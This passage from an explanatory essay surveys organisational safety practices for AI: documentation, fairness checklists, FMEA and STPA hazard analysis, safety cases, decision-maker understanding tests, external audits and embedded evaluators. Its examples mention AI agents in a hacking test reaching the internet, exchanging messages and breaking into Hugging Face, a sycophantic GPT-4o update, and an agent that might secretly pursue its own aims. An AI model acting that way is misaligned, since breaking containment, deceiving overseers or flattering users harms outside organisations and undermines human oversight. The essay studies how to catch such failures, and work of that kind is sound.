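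Boyd also wrote a candid and complete datasheet, which real teams may not do. Interviews with 14 practitioners at one large technology company found that their data documentation was largely ad hoc and short-sighted (*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*). Deng and colleagues found that documentation has since become more standard, but that teams struggle to keep it up to date as models change quickly, and that it is often unclear whose job this is. Several studies they reviewed called for documenting early choices, such as how a team formulated its problem, as well as test results. For example, a model card for CarCorp's credit model could report its accuracy correctly without explaining why the threshold was 500.

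### Checklists

A checklist turns a general principle into questions that a team must answer at particular points in a project. Many companies had published ethical principles that were too abstract to apply, so Madaio, Stark and colleagues developed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from a dozen companies, described in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020).

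The resulting *AI Fairness Checklist* includes advice to consider people who belong to several groups at once. Suppose the chest-scan model is wrong for 5% of younger women and older men, but for 15% of older women and younger men, and the four groups are equally large. A team that compares women with men, and then younger patients with older ones, will find a 10% error rate every time. An experienced tester might know to combine age and sex, and a beginner can learn to do so from the checklist.

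A checklist written for every product may be too vague to help with any particular one. Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, studied how practitioners adapt a fairness checklist to their own work. According to Deng and colleagues, data scientists and product managers rewrote items and fitted them into their existing tools, whereas earlier studies had rarely found checklists in daily use. This is some evidence that checklists can change what people do, but letting teams rewrite items also lets them change the ones they would fail.

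The better-known danger is box-ticking. Practitioners in several studies feared that a lack of time and money would reduce their work to it. If the fruit team's checklist includes the question "Have you considered customers who use plastic bags?", someone can truthfully tick yes after ten seconds' thought. An item that requires the error rate on 200 photographs of bagged fruit is harder to complete without doing the work.

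In her summary of the 2020 study in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Anne Boily points out that a procedure alone cannot overcome conflicts between values. If a manager thinks that wrong charges for bagged fruit are an acceptable price for opening by Christmas, even a good checklist item will only put the error rate on record, and the checkout will open anyway.

### Hazard analysis

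Engineers in older industries look for dangers systematically before they build something. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) divides a system or process into parts or steps and asks how each could go wrong. The analysts score every failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, its likelihood and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. An entry for the fruit checkout might look like this:

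| Step | Entry | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Name the fruit in the image | |
| Failure | The model identifies bagged apples as tomatoes | |
| Effect | The customer pays the wrong price | Severity 4 |
| Cause | The training data contain hardly any bagged fruit | Likelihood 8 |
| Current check | An accuracy test with hardly any bagged fruit | Difficulty of detection 9 |
| Risk priority number | 4 × 8 × 9 | 288 |
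| Action | Test the model on 500 photographs of bagged fruit | |

The new test might lower the difficulty of detection score from 9 to 2 and the priority number to 64. The team would know about the problem before customers did, although the model would be no better at recognising bagged apples.

Multiplying the scores can also rank a minor problem above a potentially fatal one. A failure that could kill someone but is rare and easy to detect scores 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a nuisance that scores 4 on all three scales gets 64, so a team working down the list would deal with the nuisance first.

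System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks at how people and machines control each other. It starts with the losses to avoid, then maps who can take which action and what information they receive. Analysts ask how each action could be unsafe, for example because someone fails to take it or takes it too late. For OpenAI's hacking test, an entry might read:

- **Loss:** agents break into another organisation's systems.
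- **Control:** on-call staff can stop the test, and they rely on alarms from a monitoring tool.
- **Unsafe action:** staff let the test continue after agents have reached the internet.
- **How it could happen:** another team has already seen agents exchanging messages, but the on-call staff don't know this and consider the alarm minor.
- **Requirement:** every alarm comes with earlier reports about the same test, and staff pause the test unless they can show that the alarm is false.

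In this entry, the tool raised an alarm and staff responded to it, so nothing had broken. An FMEA that examined the monitoring tool and the test environment separately could easily miss the danger. The entry is easy to write with hindsight, but an analyst working in April might have buried it among 50 other scenarios that never happened.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, asked 30 practitioners at six companies what they thought of FMEA and STPA. All 30 worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The researchers spent about five minutes explaining each method, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique as the example for STPA.

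Participants strongly agreed that the methods would give their work useful structure. They were good at naming possible failures, such as a chatbot that gives worse answers to people from poorer areas, but doubted they could find them all. One researcher said that you often can't tell whether a harm is 10% or 90% likely. If that uncertainty moves the likelihood score from 1 to 9, the risk priority number increases ninefold.

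Participants also saw organisational obstacles. A product manager said the methods were so far from the company's engineering culture that it would need to hire a new type of person and dramatically change its incentives. Some companies made ethical reviews optional and rewarded product teams for launching. Participants wanted evidence that STPA worked before they invested in it. They also doubted that either method would suit a large language model, which has no single defined use. Developers could avoid part of this problem by analysing one activity at a time, such as a hacking test, instead of everything a model might do.

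These are first impressions from people who had not used the methods on a real product, and only two of the 30 were engineers. Rismani and colleagues also cite a less favourable study by Martelaro and colleagues, who interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard-analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. Neither study shows that hazard analysis made a model safer. Hazard analysis has a good record in aviation and medical devices, but those industries also changed their regulations and organisations when they adopted it.

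### Tools built into daily work

Some researchers put help inside the software that developers already use, because people can forget a form kept in a separate folder. Researchers designed Farsight, for example, with ten industry practitioners. It helps people identify possible harms while they are building an early prototype with a language model, when it is still easy to change course. Deng and colleagues found that 19 of 161 studies proposed measures for a particular application, industry or stage of development. They also note that academic tools often fit poorly into practitioners' workflows because researchers evaluate them away from real working conditions.

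The evidence that practitioners use such tools is stronger than the evidence that they use them well. Since 2023, studies have found practitioners regularly using free software toolkits to test models for fairness, though few practitioners had heard of these toolkits before. But Balayn and colleagues reported in 2023 that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to support a claim that the model was fair. Choosing measures this way makes it easy to approve almost any model. If each of ten independent measures has a 70% chance of exposing an unfair model, there is a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) that at least one will make it look fair.

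In another study, some participants using a toolkit tried to remove bias against women by deleting the column that recorded each person's sex. This often fails because other columns, such as occupation, contain much the same information. The toolkit made it easier for them to address bias, but they still lacked the knowledge to do it well, like the engineers in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment who received clear technical advice and didn't follow it.

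A tool can also enforce a check without relying on anyone to notice a problem. The fruit team could write a program that blocks training if fewer than 15% of the photographs show bagged fruit. This check would have stopped the team from losing those photographs through its labelling rules, and it would keep working after its author left. But somebody would first have to realise that bags matter, and checking only for bags might make the team less likely to look for other gaps.

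### Safety cases

A safety case divides the claim that a system is safe enough into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. In a safety case for Anthropic's hacking tests, the main claim could have been that the tests couldn't harm outsiders, which depends on the test environment having no internet connection. The evidence for that would have been a failed attempt to open a web page from inside the environment. Anyone who tried this would have discovered the open connection. But a hurried author could have cited the statement in Claude's instructions that it had no internet access, and the safety case would have looked just as complete.

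Dividing the argument into separate claims can also make a company overconfident. If safety depends on ten independent claims and the company is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

In the past, a good safety case showed that the people who wrote it understood the system, because it was hard to write one without that understanding. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that safety cases are becoming less reliable evidence of understanding, because time pressure reduces scrutiny and AI can produce a coherent document that nobody has properly understood. OpenAI has announced that it requires safety cases, but it is too early to tell whether they improve its decisions. Companies that build products on frontier models may also need the developers' safety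 cases to use in their own, but Barrett and colleagues say that frontier developers do not currently provide them.

### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues proposed requiring whoever approves a system to show that they understand it. That person would need to understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why the company framed the decision that way. They would have to show that they can explain each of these, reason about it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They would record this evidence in a personal understanding statement, along with what they do not understand and whether it matters.

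A prediction test is probably the hardest to fake. Before OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, an examiner could have shown the manager ten new prompts and asked whether the model would flatter the user in response to each. Random guessing would get eight or more right only about 5% of the time. A manager who had read only the scores would probably have done badly, and might then have taken the testers' doubts more seriously.

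The statement also has a place for unease that the decision-maker can't yet explain, as a prompt to look for flaws in the argument. That would give a hunch some official standing, but only if it reached the decision-maker. GPT-4o's testers, for example, had a hunch but weren't the people who had to decide what to do about it.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two examples. One was an imaginary company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people, despite the danger that the agent might secretly pursue its own aims. The other was the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Working through the robot example led them to change the system, the decision and the safety argument. Among other problems, they examined what to do about the agent's code in products the company had already shipped, since switching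 off the agent would not remove it.

This suggests that the method helps its users notice gaps. But the people who devised the method ran both trials themselves, and they did not give the tests they designed for decision-makers to any decision-makers. An executive under pressure might also have an assistant or an AI model write the statement, though examining the executive in person would make that harder.

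### Audits and embedded evaluators

All the measures so far depend on the company applying them honestly. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for outside auditors who can see confidential information and check both a company's claims and its practices. They want audits to cover the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions and uses models internally. Such audits would cover tests like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

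Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly examine one system. At the second level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more and rely less on trusting the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels unachievable for now, for technical and organisational reasons.

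A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, so Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. Findings also go out of date. If a company replaces its main model every three months, a yearly audit describes the current one for at most a quarter of the time. The proposal would therefore have findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditing could turn into box-ticking. Some of them work at METR and Apollo Research, which test models for developers and might gain work from such a system, though that doesn't weaken the case for outside checks.

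In September 2026 Anthropic promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators have more time than those who test a model just before launch. At 25 sessions a day, an evaluator has about an 86% chance of seeing a fault that appears in one session in 500 over 40 days, compared with 22% over five. An embedded evaluator might also hear in the office about an alarm that would never appear in a report.

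The promises show what the companies were willing to say, but they don't show that evaluators have changed anything. Evaluators' influence depends largely on whether they can choose what to look at, publish without permission and raise concerns with someone who can stop a launch. METR and Redwood's review of the Hugging Face break-in shows the value and the limits of working inside a company. In six days, three outsiders read more than a thousand transcripts and established how many agents had taken part. But they arrived after the damage was done, and OpenAI had asked them to look only at the days around the break-in. Under the same restrictions, a permanent evaluator could have worked inside the company throughout June without learning about the first alarm.

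### What people cannot write down

Nearly all of these measures rely on writing, which suits some kinds of tacit knowledge better than others. Experts can usually write down relational knowledge, because a good form includes questions they would not otherwise think to answer. Judgements such as whether a training curve looks healthy or whether six failed experiments are enough are harder to write down. For these, a form may even do harm if people assume that completing it means they fully understand.

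Apprenticeship can pass on some of this knowledge without anyone putting it into words. An engineer who can't explain how they recognise a failing run could still sort 40 old training curves by whether the run recovered. A junior colleague could sort the same curves, and the two could discuss where they disagree. Because the company knows how each run ended, the exercise would also test whether the senior engineer's intuition is accurate enough to pass on. Deng and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Madaio and others in which practitioners learned responsible-AI work on the job from mentors, colleagues and groups with shared interests. This is evidence that people learn this way, but not that they go on to build safer models.

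Rotation moves people temporarily between teams. The best reason to expect it to help is that some of the British laboratories got their laser working by hiring someone who had already worked with one. A data scientist who spent a week on the hospital ward would see staff wheel the portable scanner to the sickest patients, and might understand the mark in the X-rays without asking about it. This would take a week of the data scientist's time, and someone who moves too often may never become expert in anything.

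In a joint review, people with different knowledge examine the same thing together instead of passing documents along. They can do this as part of a hazard analysis. One researcher told Rismani and colleagues that getting people to write down a model of an entire machine-learning system is very difficult. If the people who run the tests, answer the alarms and manage the network had to draw that model together, they would probably find that they disagreed about who could stop a test. Reviewers, like testers with a hunch, should still write down their concerns before the meeting.

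An extension of Boyd's experiment could compare these approaches with documentation. Researchers would give one group of engineers a datasheet, another a half-hour conversation with the person who collected the data, and a third both. They would record which problems each group noticed and what it did about them, then train the models and test them under changed conditions. With a small model, almost the only expense would be the engineers' time.
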